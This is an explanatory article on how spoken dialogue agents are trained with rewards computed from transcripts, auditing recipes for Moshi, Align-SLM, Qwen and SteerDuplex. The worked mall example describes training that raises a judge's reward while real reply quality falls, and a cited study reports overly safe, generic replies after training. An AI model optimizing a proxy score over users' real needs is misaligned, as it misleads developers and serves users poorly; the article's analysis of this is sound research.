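# Transcript-based rewards and tone of voice in the training of spoken dialogue agents

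## How spoken dialogue agents are built and rewarded

A spoken dialogue agent is a computer program that takes in a person's speech and answers in speech. Siri and Alexa are early examples, and ChatGPT's voice mode is a later one built around a large language model. Developers train the later agents partly by having a judge rate their replies and then making highly rated replies more likely. Often the judge receives only a text version of each reply, which is either produced by automatic speech recognition (ASR), which turns speech into text, or written by the model alongside its own speech. A training score computed from words alone is a transcript-based reward.

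*ParaS2S* (Yang, Tu and colleagues, 2025) introduces a benchmark that tests whether agents respond to tone of voice. One of its sentences is "It looks like you've outdone yourself with these answers!" The sample reply is a happy thank-you when the sentence is sincere praise, and an apology that asks what was missing when it is a sarcastic complaint. An accurate ASR system produces the same transcript in both cases. If the earlier conversation is also the same, a judge with only the transcript has to give the happy thank-you the same mark both times, even though it is the wrong reply to the sarcastic version.

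### What the voice adds to the words

Delivery is how someone says something, including pitch, loudness, pace, pauses and voice quality. Prosody is the narrower term for the pitch, rhythm, stress and phrasing of speech. Paralinguistic cues are what a listener can gather from a voice beyond its words, such as emotion, hesitation or the speaker's rough age. Researchers differ on whether these cues include sarcasm. Lin, Shivakumar and colleagues (2023), in *Paralinguistics-Enhanced Large Language Modeling of Spoken Dialogue*, class it as a "pragmatic" factor, separate from paralinguistic ones, while Yang and colleagues list it with emotion, age and gender. The wider usage is more practical for designing a reward because a transcript omits all of these cues.

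How a user sounds can change what the agent should say as well as how the agent should sound. In one of Yang and colleagues' examples, an adult and a child each ask for instructions on buying stock. The agent gives the adult the steps and tells the child that a parent or guardian may have to open the account. Two recordings like these, which have the same words but call for different replies, form a contrastive pair. *WavChat* (Ji, Chen and colleagues, 2024), a survey of the field, repeats an example in which a user says that their phone won't turn on. If the user sounds sad, the agent helps with repairs, and if the user sounds cheerful, it asks which new phone they would like.

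Not every sentence works this way. "Who is the president of the US?" has the same answer in any tone, and the words of "Wow, that's surprising" already convey the emotion. Yang and colleagues filtered out both sorts, so their benchmark tests agents on the hard cases without measuring how common those cases are. Lin and colleagues give some idea of ordinary talk. They trained classifiers to label turns in Switchboard, a collection of recorded telephone conversations, as positive, neutral or negative. Accuracy was 66.3% from the text, 65.1% from the audio and 68.1% from both. Chance is 33.3%, and an earlier study had put human performance at 84.6%. The text alone was therefore enough to do well above chance, and adding the audio raised accuracy by about two points. The models were small by later standards, and the gap to human performance suggests that they missed much of the available information.

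### Cascaded and end-to-end systems

What an agent can do with a tone of voice depends on how its developers built it. A cascaded system is a chain of three programs: ASR, a text language model, and text-to-speech synthesis (TTS), which turns text into speech. *Real-Time Short-Response Selection for Spoken Dialogue Systems* (2026) writes the chain as functions, which in simplified form are

$$\hat{y}_{\text{asr}} = f_{\text{asr}}(x_u), \qquad \hat{y}_{\text{llm}} = f_{\text{llm}}(\hat{y}_{\text{asr}}), \qquad \hat{x}_s = f_{\text{tts}}(\hat{y}_{\text{llm}})$$

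Here $x_u$ is the user's speech, $\hat{y}_{\text{asr}}$ the recognised text, $\hat{y}_{\text{llm}}$ the text of the reply and $\hat{x}_s$ the output speech. The language model's only input is $\hat{y}_{\text{asr}}$. *TASTE2* (2026) points out that emotion, prosody and speaking rate cannot influence the language model, because only text passes between the components. The TTS program likewise has to determine the delivery of a sentence from its text.

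Cascades remain the usual choice in practice. *Discourse-Aware Dual-Track Streaming Response for Low-Latency Spoken Dialogue Systems* (2026) attributes this to their modularity, which lets a developer replace one part without changing the others. The text bottleneck is less absolute than the equations suggest, because text can describe a voice. Ji and colleagues mention a system whose language model writes tags such as "cheerful" or "fast" to guide the speech synthesis. Yang and colleagues compared a plain cascade with one that received the correct transcript and a written label of the user's style, and that also chose a style for its reply. On a scale of 1 to 5, the plain cascade averaged 3.18 and the other 4.73. The two systems differed in several ways, but the result suggests that a text model can respond sensibly to tone when the tone is described in words.

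An end-to-end system is one model that takes in speech and produces speech. It represents sound as tokens, which are entries from a fixed list that stand for short stretches of audio. Moshi, an open-source model released in 2024, is a well-documented example. *RetroThinker* (2026) describes Moshi's three parallel streams: the user's audio, the system's own audio, and an "inner monologue" of the words the system is speaking, written as text and aligned in time with the speech. Every 80 milliseconds, a large network predicts the next text token, and a smaller network then predicts eight audio tokens for the voice. Each second of speech therefore has 100 audio tokens and at most 12.5 text tokens, many of which are padding.

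Moshi therefore belongs to a large middle group of models that take in and produce speech but write text before or while they speak. *TiCo* (2026) surveys 25 spoken dialogue models released between March 2022 and February 2026, and 23 of them use text when producing speech. Some generate the text first and then the speech. Others produce both at once in separate streams, as Moshi does, or alternate between text and speech tokens in a single sequence. In all these arrangements the model can, in principle, pick up the user's tone, and it can choose its own.

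Models that write text alongside their speech also give the developer a transcript, which can go straight to a judge without ASR. The transcript may not match the audio, though, because a model can write a word correctly and then garble it in speech.

### Policies, rewards and judges

In reinforcement learning, the model being trained is called a policy, and it assigns a probability to each possible reply. This probability is usually written $\pi_\theta(y \mid x)$, where $y$ is the reply, $x$ is the conversation so far, and $\theta$ stands for the model's adjustable parameters. A reward is a number given to a reply. Training adjusts $\theta$ so that replies with high rewards become more probable.

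Human listeners can supply the reward score, but more often another model does. A text judge is a language model that scores a reply from its words. In *Aligning Spoken Dialogue Models from User Interactions*, Wu, Mazaré and colleagues (2025) used Mistral Large 2 as a text judge to rate transcripts of conversations with Moshi on a five-point scale for helpfulness, safety, factual accuracy and several other qualities. One of these was "tone", which covered problems such as being overly defensive and refusing too often, and a transcript can show these. Anyone auditing a reward should check what such a label covers, since a score for tone may have nothing to do with how a voice sounds.

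An audio judge scores a reply from the sound itself. It can be a general-purpose model that accepts audio or a model trained specifically for judging. In *SDiaReward*, for example, Lu, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained a judge on pairs of spoken dialogues. Yang and colleagues used a method between text and audio judging, in which separate classifiers describe the voice in words and a text model then scores the transcript together with the description.

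### Two training methods: DPO and GRPO

Direct preference optimization (DPO) needs no separate reward model during training. It works from a fixed collection of pairs, each holding a preferred and a rejected reply to the same conversation. The training procedure minimises the following loss, which is the one Wu and colleagues state, with a term that occurs twice shortened to $h$:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\,\mathbb{E}_{\mathcal{D}}\Big[\log\sigma\big(\beta\,[\,h(y_w)-h(y_l)\,]\big)\Big], \qquad h(y) = \log \pi_\theta(y\mid x)-\log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)$$

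- $\mathcal{D}$ is the collection of pairs, and $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over it.
- $x$ is the conversation so far, $y_w$ the preferred ("winning") reply and $y_l$ the rejected ("losing") one.
- $\pi_\theta$ is the policy in training. $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is a fixed reference policy, normally a copy of the model from before this training.
- $h(y)$ compares the two policies on reply $y$. It is positive if training has made the reply more probable and negative if training has made it less probable.
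- $\beta$ is a positive number that controls how far the policy moves away from the reference.
- $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$ squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1.

At the start the two policies are the same, so $h$ is zero for both replies and the loss is $-\log 0.5$, about 0.693. Suppose training doubles the probability of the preferred reply and halves that of the rejected one. With $\beta = 0.1$, the expression inside $\sigma$ becomes $0.1 \times (\ln 2 + \ln 2) \approx 0.139$, and the loss falls to about 0.626. The formula contains no reward, because the judge chose which reply was $y_w$ before this step. If that judge had only transcripts, the transcript-based reward is in the data, and someone reading the training code would not see it.

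For a model that produces both text and speech, $\log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)$ is a sum with one term per token. Chen, Ji and colleagues (2026), in *WavAlign*, divide it by type:

$$\log \pi_\theta(y\mid x) = \sum_{i=1}^{L}\log \pi_\theta(y^T_i\mid c^T_i) + \sum_{j=1}^{M}\log \pi_\theta(y^S_j\mid c^S_j)$$

The $L$ text tokens are $y^T_i$, the $M$ speech tokens are $y^S_j$, and each $c$ is what the model conditions on when it predicts that token. A developer can keep both sums or train on the text sum alone. This choice is separate from the choice of the judge's input. Chen and colleagues, for example, give their reward model the audio of the reply but apply the resulting score only to text tokens.

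Group relative policy optimization (GRPO) works with fresh replies. For each prompt the policy produces a group of $G$ replies, a judge scores them, and training compares each score with the rest of the group. *Part I* (2025), a study of reinforcement learning for reasoning, gives the comparison, called the advantage, as

$$\hat{A}_i = \frac{r_i - \operatorname{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}{\operatorname{std}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}$$

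where $r_i$ is the score of reply $i$, mean is the group's average score and std its standard deviation. Four replies with scores 5, 4, 4 and 3 have a mean of 4 and a standard deviation of about 0.71, so their advantages are 1.41, 0, 0 and −1.41. Training raises the probability of replies with positive advantages and lowers that of replies with negative ones. It also limits the size of each step and penalises drift from a reference policy. In the standard form every token in a reply shares the same advantage, so a score earned by the words goes to the speech tokens as well. If all the scores in a group are equal, the numerator is zero for every reply. The denominator is zero too, and in practice developers add a small constant to it, written $\delta$ in *OR Else* (2026), so that the advantages come out as zero instead of undefined.

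### Word and character error rate

Word error rate (WER) measures how far a recognised text departs from the intended one. It is the smallest number of word substitutions, deletions and insertions that turn the recognised text into the intended text, divided by the number of words in the intended text. Character error rate (CER) is the same calculation on characters, and is common for languages such as Chinese that do not put spaces between words. If the agent means to say "that was great" and the ASR system writes "that was grate":

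$$\text{WER} = \tfrac{1}{3} \approx 0.33, \qquad \text{CER} = \tfrac{2}{14} \approx 0.14$$

The CER counts two edits (remove the final "e", put it back before the "a") over 14 characters, spaces included.

Developers use WER to check whether speech is intelligible. *TiCo* kept synthesised news articles for its test set only if their WER was below 0.1, but relied on human review for creative-writing prompts, because the ASR system could get rare names wrong even when the speech was clear. Developers can also use WER in training, and Yang and colleagues report that Qwen2.5-Omni's developers used it as a preference signal. WER is then a simple transcript-based reward, under which a bored "that was great" and a delighted one both score a perfect zero if the ASR system gets the words right.

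### Why developers reward transcripts

Developers use transcript-based rewards largely because they can reuse work done for text models. In a cascade, an ordinary text model decides what to say, so developers can align the whole system as text, as Wu and colleagues note, using existing chatbot methods and data. Developers of end-to-end systems also borrow heavily from text work. Chen and colleagues drew much of their training material from text collections, such as sets of school mathematics and science questions, and two of their three benchmarks grade only the text of a reply. Chatbot preference data is not ideal for speech because it is full of long answers, bullet lists and code that nobody would want read aloud. But it is still far easier to obtain than expressive speech with style labels, which Yang and colleagues describe as expensive to collect.

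Training also requires a lot of scoring. Yang and colleagues' GRPO runs used 32 prompts per batch and 8 replies per prompt, or 256 scores before each update. At ten seconds a reply, a single listener would need about 43 minutes for one batch. Wu and colleagues call human listening intractable at scale, and their text judge helped produce 283,740 preference pairs. Machines can judge the voice, but this can also be slow. Yang and colleagues' pipeline, which used several classifiers and calls to a language model, took too long for live training, so they trained a smaller model to imitate it.

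Automatic judges have also been better at assessing words than sound. Chen and colleagues found that reward models' scores matched human judgments more closely and consistently on the meaning of a reply than on its acoustic quality. Lu and colleagues tested Gemini 2.5 Pro, a general-purpose model that accepts audio. It picked the more conversational wording in 98.8% of pairs, but when the wording was identical, it chose a human recording over a synthetic copy only 72.6% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. Their specially trained judge reached 96.6% on that task, so the weakness is not inherent to audio judging. Telling a recording from a synthetic copy is a different skill from judging whether a tone suits the moment. Still, a developer choosing among off-the-shelf judges had good reason to trust the ones that work on text.

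Protecting users' privacy can remove information about tone of voice before training begins. Wu and colleagues collected live conversations from users of Moshi, transcribed the users' side and discarded the recordings. They then used a TTS program to recreate the audio for training from the transcripts. They kept the timing of the words, but acknowledge that the speakers' identity and subtler prosody were lost.

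## Finding out what a reward can hear

Information about a voice can drop out of training at several points. Developers may delete the recordings, give the judge a transcript, or apply the score to only some of the model's outputs. The name of a reward rarely shows which of these happened, so an auditor has to follow the data. Four questions cover the route:

1. Do the developers keep the user's audio or replace it?
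2. Does the judge receive sound or text?
3. If it receives text, is that an ASR transcript of the speech or the text that the model wrote?
4. Which tokens does the loss update?

The policy conditions on the user's audio, and the judge may use it as evidence. If the developers replace the audio with synthetic speech made from a transcript, neither the policy nor the judge receives the original tone. If they keep the recording but give the judge only a transcript, the policy can still pick up the tone, but the score cannot depend on it. An auditor can check what the policy and the judge receive by tracing one user turn from the microphone to the training batch and noting every step that turns sound into text or text into sound.

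The scoring code determines what the judge receives, which may be more than the words but less than the full recording. For example, a transcript with timestamps shows pauses and interruptions but omits pitch and loudness. A judge that receives a recording may still make no use of the voice in it. *Do Audio Language Models Use Paralinguistic Evidence?* (2026) checks for this with counterfactual audits. A developer can run a simple version by giving the judge recordings of the same sentence spoken in two ways and comparing the scores. Chen and colleagues warn that a better-calibrated audio judge might have changed their findings.

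The source of the scored text determines which speech faults can affect the reward. An ASR transcript is made from the agent's audio, so a mumbled word can lower the score, but so can a recognition error that is not the agent's fault. Text that the model wrote alongside its speech stays the same even if the speech comes out badly, so faults in the speech can't affect the score.

Training directly adjusts only the outputs whose tokens are included in the loss. A loss on text tokens can still change the voice, because much of the same network helps produce both text and speech.

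A recipe with several rewards, such as the one in Arora and colleagues' multi-reward study of 2026, needs a separate set of answers for each reward. The questions about audio, judge and text also apply to evaluations, because a test that uses transcripts misses the same things as a reward that uses them.

### Wu and colleagues' training of Moshi

Wu and colleagues' work on Moshi is a good case for the audit because they document the whole pipeline, including the judge's prompts. Moshi is full-duplex (it can listen and speak at the same time), so it can get the timing of a reply wrong as well as the content. Wu and colleagues put it online, where a large group of users talked to it about whatever they liked.

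Wu and colleagues replaced the users' audio with synthetic speech and kept only the words and their timing, both of which came from Whisper, an ASR model. The rest of the delivery came from the TTS program rather than the users, so the training data could hardly have preserved the difference between a sincere user and a sarcastic one who said the same sentence.

The paper is inconsistent about the source of Moshi's audio. According to a figure caption, a TTS model synthesised both sides of the conversation, but according to the method section, Wu and colleagues kept Moshi's original audio and synthesised only the new replies written by a language model. If the method section is right, many pairs contain a synthetic preferred reply and a rejected reply in Moshi's original audio, so the two could differ in sound for reasons unrelated to the judge's decision.

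The judge, Mistral Large 2, received only text. The appendix defines its "tone" score more broadly than the main text does, as whether a reply is lively and engaging and doesn't seem lazy or tired. A listener would judge that partly from the voice. The definition of instruction following excludes requests to whisper or change tonality, which the judge could not check from a transcript.

When a reply had a content fault, Mistral also wrote the preferred version. Its instructions were to write a short, very informal reply that was "a bit funny and cheerful" and suited the dialogue. The preferred reply to a distressed user could therefore have been cheerful if the distress was audible only in their voice. For timing faults, the preferred reply came at a better moment, such as after the user had finished speaking. Wu and colleagues wrote a program to detect timing faults because language models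 are unreliable at interpreting timestamps.

Wu and colleagues extracted a timestamped transcription alongside Moshi's audio, which suggests that the judge scored ASR output, although they do not explicitly rule out that it scored Moshi's own text. When Mistral wrote a new reply, it rated the improvement from 0 to 3 before any audio of that reply existed, so the rating could not reflect how the synthetic version sounded.

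The loss used the probabilities of text tokens only. Let $T^y$ be the text tokens of reply $y$, $A^y$ its audio tokens and $A'^y$ the user's audio during the reply. The probability in the loss is

$$\pi^T(y\mid x)=\pi(T^y\mid x,A^y,A'^y)$$

The reply's audio appears only after the bar, as part of the context for predicting the text. With $h^T$ as the earlier $h$ computed from these text probabilities, the training objective is the DPO loss with a correction for length:

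$$\mathcal{L}=-\,\mathbb{E}_{\mathcal{D}}\left[\log\sigma\left(\frac{\beta}{|y_w|}\,h^T(y_w)-\frac{\beta}{|y_l|}\,h^T(y_l)\right)\right]$$

Dividing by the length $|y|$ keeps a long reply from counting more simply because it has more tokens.

Wu and colleagues left out the audio probabilities because early experiments with both text and audio tokens gave unstable training and poor results. In their later comparison, text-only training raised Moshi's average on question answering from 36.1% to 39.2%, while three ways of adding the audio tokens lowered it to between 34.3% and 35.5%. Two of the three also slightly lowered its safety score. The third, which trained the audio tokens with an ordinary prediction loss, scored 78.3% on safety, against 77.8% for text-only training.

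They suggest this may have happened because their method corrected content and timing without ensuring that the preferred replies sounded better. If so, the audio tokens added a comparison that no judge had made. The result is evidence against including those tokens in this particular loss, but much weaker evidence against training audio tokens on pairs that someone has chosen for their delivery.

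### What the gains and the human ratings measured

Wu and colleagues describe the dataset as more than 150,000 preference pairs, counting only the 154,301 with unique contexts. The earlier figure of 283,740 includes several pairs from the same dialogue. Of the unique pairs, 57% had only a timing fault, 20% had only a content fault and 23% had both. The final training run used 93,490 pairs, 73% of which had a content fault.

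Average accuracy on three question-answering benchmarks rose by 3.1 percentage points, and the average on two safety benchmarks rose by 6.9 points, from 70.9% to 77.8%. In one example, a user asks how to break into a house. The original Moshi offers tips, while the trained version declines and asks whether the user has another question. Wu and colleagues computed both benchmark averages from ASR transcripts of the replies.

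The gain in question answering may come more from timing than from wording. Training on 30,045 pairs that differed only in their text raised the average from 36.1% to 36.7%, while training on 72,223 pairs that contrasted silence with an answer raised it to 39.4%. The second set was more than twice as large, which may explain some of the difference, but the result suggests that Moshi improved partly by answering more readily. Its average output before a sustained pause also rose from 20.8 words to 88.5 with the silence-and-answer pairs, and to 51.4 with the final mix.

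In the human evaluation, fluent English speakers talked to the original and trained versions in conversations lasting from 30 seconds to a little over two minutes, producing four hours of conversation with each. Other people then rated the conversations for coherence, engagement and helpfulness. They preferred the trained model on all three in conversations of about 30 seconds. In longer conversations it remained more engaging, but with trade-offs in coherence and relevance.

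These raters only read transcripts of the conversations. In their guide, a middling engagement score meant a tone that was "still somewhat flat", so they had to infer flatness from the wording. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that the evaluation may under-represent acoustic and prosodic qualities and suggest listening tests for future work.

The study could not have measured whether training changed how well Moshi responded to a user's tone, because the preference data no longer contained the original tones and the benchmarks did not compare replies to the same words in different voices. It also could not have measured whether Moshi's own delivery became warmer, flatter or less suited to the conversation. This does not show that the training did any harm, and Moshi may have kept whatever sensitivity to tone it had before.

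Two smaller findings show why the sound should be checked even when the loss covers only text. When Wu and colleagues trained Moshi only on pairs with different wording, it sometimes became worse at handling silence and produced noise. They observed this qualitatively and warn that their validation metrics can miss such faults. They also used the same data to train a version of Moshi with a slightly different voice. The word error rate between its text and the ASR transcript of its speech rose from 3.78% to 5.88%, while the rate for the original voice fell from 5.70% to 4.89%. Wu and colleagues attribute the rise to a mismatch between the new voice and the voice in the training data.

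### Earlier recipes that updated speech tokens

A transcript-based reward can also train speech tokens directly. *Align-SLM* (Lin, Shivakumar and colleagues, 2024) did this with TWIST, a speech model that produces no text. The task was to continue a recording of someone reading aloud, not to converse with a user. TWIST received about three seconds of the recording and produced several continuations. Whisper transcribed them, and a small Mistral model rated each transcript from 1 to 5 for how likely and meaningful it was as a continuation. DPO then made the speech tokens of highly rated continuations more probable.

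The developers kept the input recording, but the model received a reduced version of it. Each token was one of 500 sound categories that mainly capture content, and the system merged consecutive repeats, which removes much of the information about duration. An auditor who learns that a recording was kept should therefore also check how the model encodes audio.

The method improved meaning. The larger model's accuracy on a spoken test of choosing a story's ending rose from 75.4% to 83.8%, and to 86.8% with more data and gradually stricter selection of pairs. In listening tests, Lin and colleagues reported an advantage in meaningfulness. An automatic estimate of audio quality rose from 3.80 to 4.08 for the larger model and barely changed for the smaller one, from 3.99 to 3.98. Neither the listening result nor the audio estimate shows whether the delivery suited the words.

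Their work also shows that training on two scores computed from the same transcript can have different effects. In one version they replaced Mistral's rating with perplexity, a measure of how surprising a language model finds a text, where lower is better. Repetitive speech can get a very low perplexity, so they filtered it out. Training cut the smaller model's perplexity from 114.9 to 52.1, but its accuracy on the story test fell from 69.7% to 67.7%. With Mistral's ratings, accuracy rose to 74.2%. An audit therefore needs to establish how a judge scores text as well as whether it receives text.

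*Qwen2.5-Omni Technical Report* (2025) describes a two-part agent. The Thinker takes in speech and other inputs and writes the reply, and the Talker turns the Thinker's output into speech tokens. That output includes both the text and the Thinker's internal representations, which can carry information about the intended tone. Qwen's developers applied direct preference optimization (DPO) to the Talker because noisy pretraining data had led to pronunciation errors and other faults. Each preference pair contained a good and a bad spoken version of a reply, ranked by word error rate (WER) and a "punctuation pause error rate".

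The pause measure, judging by its name, checks whether the Talker pauses where the punctuation indicates, so it adds a little information about delivery. Neither measure checks whether the voice suits the user's mood. The pairs came from request and response text with reference speech, and the ranking did not use the user's tone.

After this training, WER on a difficult set of sentences fell from 7.97% to 6.54%. *Qwen2.5-Omni Technical Report* also reports that the Talker learned prosody and emotion, but at an earlier stage, when it imitated a large collection of spoken dialogues. An agent can therefore have an expressive voice even if its reward barely accounts for expression. Such a reward does not determine whether preference training keeps that expressiveness.

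### SteerDuplex and other recipes of 2026

SteerDuplex is a version of Moshi designed to follow spoken requests about tone, persona, accent and speed. *STEERDUPLEX* (Tyagi, Selvakumar and colleagues, 2026) used Gemini 3.6 Flash as both a text judge and an audio judge. The text judge supplied part of the training reward. The audio judge compared a reply with a reference recording of the requested delivery, and was used only to evaluate the reported model. Readers who see the audio judge's scores in the results could easily assume that training used them too.

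Training used a variant of GRPO that normalises each reward before adding them together:

$$\hat{A}_i=\sum_k w_k\,\frac{R_i^{(k)}-\operatorname{mean}(R^{(k)})}{\operatorname{std}(R^{(k)})+\epsilon}$$

Here $R_i^{(k)}$ is the score of reply $i$ on reward $k$, $w_k$ is that reward's weight and $\epsilon$ is a small constant. Rewards for timing had a weight of 1.0. The text judge had a weight of 0.75 and scored only ordinary turns and interruptions. Other rewards encouraged the model to keep talking when it should, and a check on the waveform rejected silent or distorted audio. If the replies in a group differed only in delivery, a consistent text judge would contribute zero to every advantage.

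Tyagi and colleagues kept the user's audio as input to the model during this training. The text judge received the user's latest request and a transcript of the reply, with instructions to put content ahead of polished delivery. The transcript could have been either ASR output or Moshi's inner monologue. The loss applied directly to text tokens, including the padding that marks time between words, but not to audio tokens. Padding affects when the model speaks, so leaving it out would have removed part of the training signal for timing.

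The improvements were mostly in behaviour that these rewards could detect. Correct responses to interruptions rose from 72.5% to 82.5%. On the test of requested content and delivery, the model went from meeting 63.75% of the criteria to 65.22%, a change about as large as the variation between runs. Most of the progress on delivery had come earlier, from supervised training. After that stage, 65.1% of test replies met every audio criterion, compared with 20.55% for the original Moshi.

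Tyagi and colleagues used TTS to produce the users' requests in a neutral, conversational voice, so the test can show whether the agent follows a request to sound excited, but not whether it detects that a user is upset.

Replacing the text judge with the audio judge would not have been enough either. The audio judge agreed with human labels about 76% of the time with a reference recording and 62% without one. In small separate experiments, Tyagi and colleagues trained models on one type of reward at a time. With text criteria alone, 47 of 96 sampled replies were empty, and with audio criteria alone, 41 were.

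Other reports from 2026 describe their rewards too generally for this audit. *Qwen3.5-Omni Technical Report* (2026) says that the Talker was trained with DPO on human preferences and then with GSPO, a relative of GRPO, on "rule-based rewards". People could have listened to the replies or read them before choosing, and a rule could measure WER or pitch. *Qwen3.8-Omni* (2026) describes training the Thinker on human preferences and then using it to reward the Talker. Thinkers in this family accept audio, so the reward might reflect how a reply sounds, but the description fits a score for its text equally well. An auditor would need to see the scoring code or an example of the judge's input.

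*StepAudio 3 Gen Technical Report* (2026) describes a model that generates speech and other audio from written instructions, so it has no user voice to keep or replace. Its speech prompts contain an exact transcript and requirements for role and style. An ASR system transcribes the output, and the reward includes the word or character error rate (WER or CER) against the requested words. GRPO then updates 16 layers of audio tokens, so a score based on words directly changes how the output sounds.

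In the table, "unclear" means that the description of the reward fits more than one answer.

| Recipe | User's audio | Judge's input | Source of the text | Tokens in the loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Align-SLM, Lin and colleagues | Kept, but as tokens that mainly capture content; read speech, no dialogue | Text | ASR | Speech |
| *Qwen2.5-Omni Technical Report* | No role in the ranking; pairs built from request and response text | Text for WER, plus a pause measure | ASR | Speech (Talker) |
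| Moshi, Wu and colleagues | Replaced by TTS, with word timing kept | Text with timing | Probably ASR for Moshi's replies; a language model wrote the new ones | Text |
| *Qwen3.5-Omni Technical Report* | Unclear | Unclear | Unclear | Speech (Talker) |
| *StepAudio 3 Gen Technical Report* | None; written instructions | Text for the WER or CER part | ASR | Audio |
| SteerDuplex, Tyagi and colleagues | Kept | Text, plus timing and waveform checks | Unclear | Text, including padding |
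| *Qwen3.8-Omni* | Unclear | Unclear | Unclear | Speech (Talker) |

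## What a transcript reward can and cannot teach, in cascaded and end-to-end systems

A transcript-based reward can teach an agent a good deal. In *Advancing Speech Understanding in Speech-Aware Language Models with GRPO*, Elmakies, Aronowitz and colleagues (2025) used one to train IBM's Granite Speech models, which take in speech and answer in text. The reward was BLEU, a measure of how many short word sequences an answer shares with a reference answer. On a test of questions about audiobook recordings, the smaller model's BLEU rose from 27.7 to 44.9. Training it to imitate the reference answers instead raised BLEU to 40.9. The model had no earlier training on such questions, which left plenty of room to improve. METEOR, an overlap score that the reward did not use, also rose, from 53.0 to 68.5.

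Text judges can also teach an agent to word its replies for speech, because a transcript shows whether a sentence is stiff or full of written-style phrasing. *Speech-Worthy Alignment for Japanese SpeechLLMs via Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) describes training a model to drop its written style for natural spoken Japanese. The developers kept a preference pair only if the best reply scored at least 90 and the rejected reply scored far lower. For example, if the best reply scored 90, the rejected one had to score below 60.

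Billa (2026), in *The Cascade Equivalence Hypothesis*, gives a way to say when the words are enough. Let $A$ be the audio, $T$ its transcript and $Y$ the correct answer to some question about it. The "acoustic surplus" is

$$\Delta I_Y = I(A;Y) - I(T;Y)$$

where $I$ is mutual information, the amount by which knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another. Suppose happy and angry people say a sentence equally often. The transcript then gives no information about the speaker's mood, a perfectly clear recording gives one bit, and the surplus is one bit. Billa calls a task text-sufficient if the surplus is close to zero, and lists factual questions and topic classification as examples. Emotion recognition and sarcasm detection are text-insufficient. For a reward, the surplus matters only if the missing information would change which reply is best.

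### Why two deliveries share one best reply

Let $x$ be the audio that the policy receives, $t$ the transcript of the conversation so far, and $r(t,y)$ the score of reply $y$. The policy's average score on that recording is

$$J(x)=\sum_y \pi(y\mid x)\,r(t,y)\;\le\;\max_y r(t,y)$$

The inequality holds because an average can't exceed its largest term. A policy reaches the maximum by always giving a top-scoring reply.

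In a contrastive pair, two recordings $x_1$ and $x_2$ have the same transcript $t$. Every reply $y$ gets the same score $r(t,y)$ for both recordings, so the same reply is best for both. A policy that answers the two recordings differently can at most tie with the best policy that ignores the difference. This is true of any text judge, however capable, and more training data doesn't change it.

The argument holds only when the transcripts match, and sometimes they don't. Lin and colleagues give the example of someone saying "Umm ... I think it wasn't a bad game" in a negative tone. The words lean positive or neutral, but an ASR system that writes down the "Umm" preserves some of the hesitation. In their own experiments, they removed laughter and noise markers from the transcripts. An auditor should look for cleaning steps like this, because they remove some of the few cues to tone that text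 can hold.

Reference answers are a more useful exception. Suppose someone listens to the angry recording and writes a suitable reply, which BLEU then compares with the agent's words. BLEU handles only text, but the happy and angry recordings have different references, so different replies score highest. A developer who can't pay people to listen to every sampled reply might still be able to pay them to listen once to each prompt. The advantage disappears if a language model writes the references from transcripts.

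### A worked example: the new mall

Yang and colleagues' benchmark includes the sentence "The city is planning to build a new mall near my house." In their sample replies, the agent tells a happy speaker that the mall will bring shops and restaurants to explore, and asks an angry speaker what worries them most. The scores below are invented to show how a reward might score replies to such a sentence.

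| Reply | User is happy | User is angry |
|---|---|---|
| Congratulation | 5 | 1 |
| Commiseration | 1 | 5 |
| Neutral question | 3.5 | 3.5 |

A text judge doesn't know the user's mood. Let $p$ be its guess at the probability that the user is happy, and suppose it gives each reply the average of the two scores, weighted by that guess:

$$\text{congratulation: } 5p+(1-p)=1+4p, \qquad \text{commiseration: } p+5(1-p)=5-4p, \qquad \text{neutral: } 3.5$$

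Congratulation earns a higher expected reward than the neutral question when $1+4p>3.5$, or $p>0.625$, and commiseration does when $p<0.375$. Between those values the neutral question earns the most, so the reward trains the agent to ask it of everyone. Above 0.625, the agent learns to congratulate everyone, including people who are furious about the mall. A policy that could tell the moods apart could earn 5 every time, but only if the judge also had information about the speaker's mood.

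The judge's guess may also be wrong. Suppose half of the people who say this sentence are angry, but the judge treats malls as usually good news and estimates a 0.75 probability that the user is happy. It gives congratulation a 4 and the neutral question 3.5. Training therefore replaces neutral questions with congratulations, and the recorded reward rises from 3.5 to 4. The average score based on the users' real moods falls from 3.5 to 3. A developer watching only the reward would think the agent had improved.

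Real judges may not average over the user's possible moods. A judge that picks the likelier mood and scores as if it were certain would give congratulation a 5 even at $p=0.55$, and the neutral question would never score highest. The judge's prompt can influence this, for example by including an instruction to consider how the user might have sounded, but the best result is still a hedge like the neutral question.

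Arora, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Optimizing Conversational Quality in Spoken Dialogue Systems*, report that their system occasionally gave overly safe or generic replies after training with a text judge. Either hedging between moods or a general preference for inoffensive answers could explain this, and their results can't distinguish the two.

An agent may already respond to tone before this training starts. If a developer maximises the average reward minus GRPO's drift penalty, which has weight $\beta$, the best policy is

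$$\pi^*(y\mid x)=\frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\,e^{\,r(t,y)/\beta}}{Z(x)}$$

where $Z(x)$ makes the probabilities add up to 1. The user's tone can still affect the reply through the reference policy $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, but the factor that comes from the reward is the same for both recordings.

Suppose the original agent congratulates 80% of happy speakers and 20% of angry ones, and otherwise commiserates. The judge again guesses 0.75, so congratulation gets a reward of 4 and commiseration gets 2. With $\beta=1$, training multiplies the odds of congratulation by $e^2\approx7.4$ for both kinds of speaker. The agent now congratulates 97% of happy speakers and 65% of angry ones. It still distinguishes between them, with the ratio of their odds unchanged at 16 to 1, but most angry speakers now get the wrong reply. GRPO also rescales rewards within each group, so its numbers would differ.

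Raising $\beta$ reduces this shift and preserves more of the agent's earlier behaviour, but it slows progress on everything else. Elmakies and colleagues found that a $\beta$ of 0.02 worked well on their tasks. Higher values reduced the reward, and training diverged without the penalty.

### What happens to the agent's own voice

The policy produces the agent's delivery as well as its words, so training can change the delivery even if no judge assesses it. The clearest example is standard GRPO, where every text and speech token in a reply shares one advantage.

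If the replies in a group have the same words but differ in delivery, a consistent text judge gives them all the same score. Each reply's advantage is then zero, so the reward doesn't favor one delivery over another.

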